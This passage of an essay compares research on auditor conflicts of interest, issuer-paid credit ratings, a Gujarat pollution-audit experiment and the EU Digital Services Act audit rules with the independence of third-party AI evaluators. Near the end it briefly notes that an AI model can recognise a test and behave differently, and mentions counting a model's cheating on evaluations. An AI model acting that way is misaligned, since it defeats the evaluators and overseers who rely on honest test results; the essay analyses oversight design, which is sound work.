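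*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the new figures to look for signs of leniency at 3,074 companies. It concentrated on companies whose profits were within a cent per share of what stock market analysts had forecast. Managers hate to fall just short, and they can often make up the missing cent by changing an estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay, though a strict auditor might object. If selling consulting made no difference to auditors' strictness, companies that bought a lot of it from their auditors should have missed the forecast by a cent about as often as other companies.

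Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor payments on other services missed the earnings forecast less often, and more often met it or beat it by a cent. A typical company's chance of meeting the forecast or beating it by a cent was 8% higher in the top quarter for this share than in the bottom quarter. Companies with a larger share also had larger "discretionary accruals", which are differences between profit and cash that a company's industry doesn't explain and which may be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. By contrast, companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these warning signs. The drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on this study.

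Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the earlier tests, adjusting for each company's performance. They got different results for accruals and found no statistically significant link between fees and whether companies met forecasts.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied a more serious decision, whether to issue a "going concern" warning. Auditors are supposed to give this warning when they doubt that a company can stay in business, but the company will usually want to avoid it because it scares off lenders. The study found no significant link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

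### Why the studies disagree

These researchers were partly measuring different things. If an auditor gives no warning and the company then goes bankrupt, everyone can see the mistake and investors may sue. DeFond and colleagues think the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs anything an auditor could gain by keeping quiet. A company can often find an extra cent of profit within the rules, so an auditor risks much less by allowing it. Consulting fees could therefore influence small judgements but not the decision to warn of a possible bankruptcy.

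That doesn't explain the disagreement with Ashbaugh and colleagues, who were looking at the same small judgements. The statistics matter here because a fast-growing company might have unusual accruals for innocent reasons and also need a lot of consultants, so the two would go together even if its auditor was strict. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023) reviewed 124 studies in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*. They report that Ashbaugh's team did find a link between fees and the overall size of discretionary accruals, but none for accruals that raised profits, which are the ones a company would most want a lenient auditor to accept.

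All the measures are also noisy. A clean report indicates leniency only if the accounts were wrong, and a consultant may have solved the problem that would otherwise have led to a warning. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that some studies found nothing because their measures were too weak to detect an effect. Results also vary between countries and samples. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied Australian audits of companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who received higher fees for other services gave fewer going-concern warnings.

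Politics may have influenced which studies were published. Habib quotes another scholar, Francis, who believed that the study by Frankel's team upset the accounting establishment and that some academics sympathised. Leading accounting journals rarely publish replications or studies that find no effect, but they published several on this subject. The replications may still be right, but this is a reason not to settle the question by counting papers.

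Habib combined 42 studies and found a correlation of 0.02 between higher fees for non-audit services and lower-quality financial reporting, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.026. The link is very unlikely to be chance, but fees account for only about 0.04% of the variation in measured quality. The average could hide larger effects, because results vary between studies far more than chance would explain. When Habib used total fees paid to the auditor instead, the correlation fell to 0.009 and was no longer statistically significant. That counts against the simple theory that auditors are most lenient with the clients who pay them most.

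Quick and colleagues reach a similar verdict from more recent evidence. Of the 19 studies of going-concern warnings they list, ten found no effect, four linked higher fees to fewer warnings, and five had mixed results. They conclude that research has not clearly shown that audits are worse when the auditor also sells other services, but has mostly found that investors trust those audits less. Tax advice seems to do less harm than other consulting.

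Two studies in their review come closest to testing self-review. In one, insurers that bought actuarial services from their auditors had less reliable reserves for future claims, which actuaries estimate and auditors then check. In the other, companies that used their auditor for internal audit work had a lower risk of misleading accounts. Congress banned auditors from providing either service to companies they audit. It was probably right about the first, but for the second, the auditor's extra knowledge of the company may have mattered more than its independence.

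### Accountants have a rulebook and many clients

The studies that found no effect offer only limited reassurance about AI evaluators. A large accounting firm has so many clients that it can afford to lose one, and investors can sue it. Apollo depends far more on OpenAI than such a firm does on any one client, and people who relied on a system card have no obvious way to sue the evaluators it cites. If fear of lawsuits keeps accountants honest, as DeFond and colleagues suggest, something else will have to keep AI evaluators honest.

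Auditors also have detailed rules to apply, so a regulator can later establish that an auditor approved figures it should have rejected. An evaluator that calls a model's safeguards "adequate" has no comparable rules to follow. Much of an evaluator's work resembles the small, defensible judgements in the study by Frankel's team more than the going-concern warnings.

The findings about trust apply more easily to AI evaluation. Investors valued companies less when their auditors did a lot of other business with them, even though researchers found little evidence that the audits were worse. An AI evaluator with a product to sell could similarly lose readers' trust even if it never changed a finding.

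European governments have tried two remedies milder than a ban. Quick and colleagues describe an EU rule that caps an auditor's fees for other services at 70% of its average audit fees from the same client over the previous three years. If Apollo earned $1m a year from testing OpenAI's models (an invented figure), such a cap would let it sell OpenAI up to $700,000 worth of Watcher, but wouldn't limit sales to the businesses that use OpenAI's agents. Britain told its four largest accounting firms to separate their audit and consulting operations by June 2024. A similar separation would fit Apollo's case better, because it would apply whoever bought Watcher.

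### When Standard & Poor's changed customers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of corporate bonds until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970, so for a few years investors paid S&P while issuers paid Moody's.

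Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. This is a better test than the accounting studies offer, because a change in the economy or in a borrower's finances should have affected both agencies' ratings of that borrower's bonds.

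The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a typical bond by a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect on any one bond was therefore too small for anyone to spot from a single rating.

S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for example where the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. This makes it less likely that ratings rose because S&P learned more about companies once they became its customers, since better information should have lowered some ratings as well as raising others. However, the comparison doesn't show which agency had been more accurate, and a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong.

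Later research supports the same conclusion. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites evidence that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side.

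Charging investors doesn't remove bias either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a risky, high-paying bond also wants it to have a good rating. AI evaluators could develop a similar bias if business customers paid them and a clean certificate protected those customers in court.

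The S&P result is the best evidence that an examiner can drift towards its customers' wishes without making any single scandalous decision. A drift of that size would be hard to detect among AI evaluators. Researchers would need a fee-charging evaluator and a donor-funded one to judge the same models on the same scale, and far more models than the leading developers release. Apollo and METR have both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but they tested it for different things.

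Rating agencies also depend less than AI evaluators on cooperation from the companies they assess. An agency paid by investors can work from a company's published accounts, but nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Changing who pays would therefore remove less of the pressure on AI evaluators than it did on rating agencies in the bond market.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

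The most direct evidence comes from an experiment Duflo and colleagues ran in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier factories have had to commission a pollution audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the plant's chimneys and waste pipes, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (around $500), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

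The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the plants at random and left the others under the old rules, so that any later difference between the groups would come from the new system and not from the type of plant. They changed four things:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, so a plant could neither shop for a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one.
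- **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they had no business to win or lose.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

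Towards the end, the same colleges also checked some of the plants audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions at the plants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
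| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors apparently invented figures low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious. They reported only 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining gap in the particle readings shows that some continued.

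Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same year, and those firms reported more truthfully under the new rules. So the improvement can't be due to honest firms volunteering for the new system. A firm's record of honest work for one client is weak evidence of how it will behave for another with different terms, which matters when an AI evaluator cites its reputation.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. The number of plants within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but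 in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the experiment lasted only two years, and that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have learned to collude.

### Which change did the work?

The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees and back-checks, and had too few plants to test each change separately. It therefore doesn't prove that a pooled fund would make AI evaluators more truthful if developers still chose them and nobody repeated their tests.

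Two comparisons suggest that pay for accuracy and surprise back-checks made auditors more accurate. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped, while those reported under the old system stayed flat. Auditors who had recently faced a surprise back-check at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other plants under those rules. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else might explain the results.

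The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and one who was back-checked but not randomly assigned would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Their argument is not an experimental result, but it fits the failure of Gujarat's earlier safeguards, which left plants to hire their own auditors.

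### Trying it on AI models

The pooled AI Assessment Fund is the proposal closest to the Gujarat system, but it would need a larger supply of evaluators. In the second year, 34 audit firms, all certified for the same job, worked at the plants in the study. OpenAI's four embedded assessors have different specialities, and if only one organisation can run a particular virology test, drawing lots won't change who runs it. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about the client, as an evaluator inside an AI developer does.

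Back-checks suit AI evaluations that produce factual results. A second team could repeat a hacking test on the same version of a model, with the same tools and computing budget, and compare the scores. In the previous section's hypothetical market of 40 evaluations a year, repeating 20% would mean eight extra tests, costing $2.4m to $4.8m in total. That is affordable, but if four evaluators shared the work, each would be judged on only about two results, so one unlucky test could decide who got the bonus.

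Back-checks are much less useful for judgements than for measurements. In Gujarat, both teams took the same kind of reading at the same pipe and could compare it with a legal limit. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that two honest evaluators could have published very different results. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, they might mainly learn to guess what that team would say.

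The Gujarat audits had another weakness that would be worse in AI. Plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment harder that day. Unannounced visits would solve this problem at a factory, but not with an AI model that can recognise a test from the task itself and behave differently.

The regulator in Gujarat also had power over the plants. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse access unless the law required it to cooperate, and a truthful report would change the developer's behaviour only if the developer feared the consequences.

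### The European rule for online platforms

The European Union already requires companies in another industry to cooperate with independent auditors. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. The company must give them access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions.

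The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but Article 37 sets three limits:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The first limit would make the most difference in AI. Because the audits are annual, the two 12-month periods would leave no time when a regular auditor could sell the company related services. Gray Swan could not install its filter at a developer and then audit the developer's safeguards. Goodfire would have to choose between selling OpenAI its platform and auditing the work done with it. Apollo's help with OpenAI's monitoring feature in September would probably have disqualified it from auditing OpenAI's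 monitoring in November, if the help counted as a separate service. METR and Transluce would have little to change.

The phrase "related to the matters under audit" is open to interpretation. A developer could buy biology tests from an evaluator that audits its cybersecurity, and the evaluator would still have a reason to protect that income. The limit also covers only sales to the audited company, as does the EU's fee cap for accountants.

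The ten-year limit would not affect evaluators as young as Apollo and METR for years. Gujarat's stricter three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Duflo and colleagues recall that in 2002 three former heads of the American stock market regulator asked Congress to make auditor rotation compulsory, without success. Rotation would be even harder in AI, where a developer might run out of qualified evaluators before the first could return.

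The ban on contingent fees would make the least difference, because OpenAI, Apollo and SecureBio already follow such a ban. The duty to give auditors access would make the most difference to METR and Transluce, which depend on OpenAI for access but not for fees. The strength of such a duty would depend on its wording. A platform's auditor can ask for data relevant to a duty in the Act, but an AI evaluator who wanted a model's training records would first need a law specifying what the developer had to prove.
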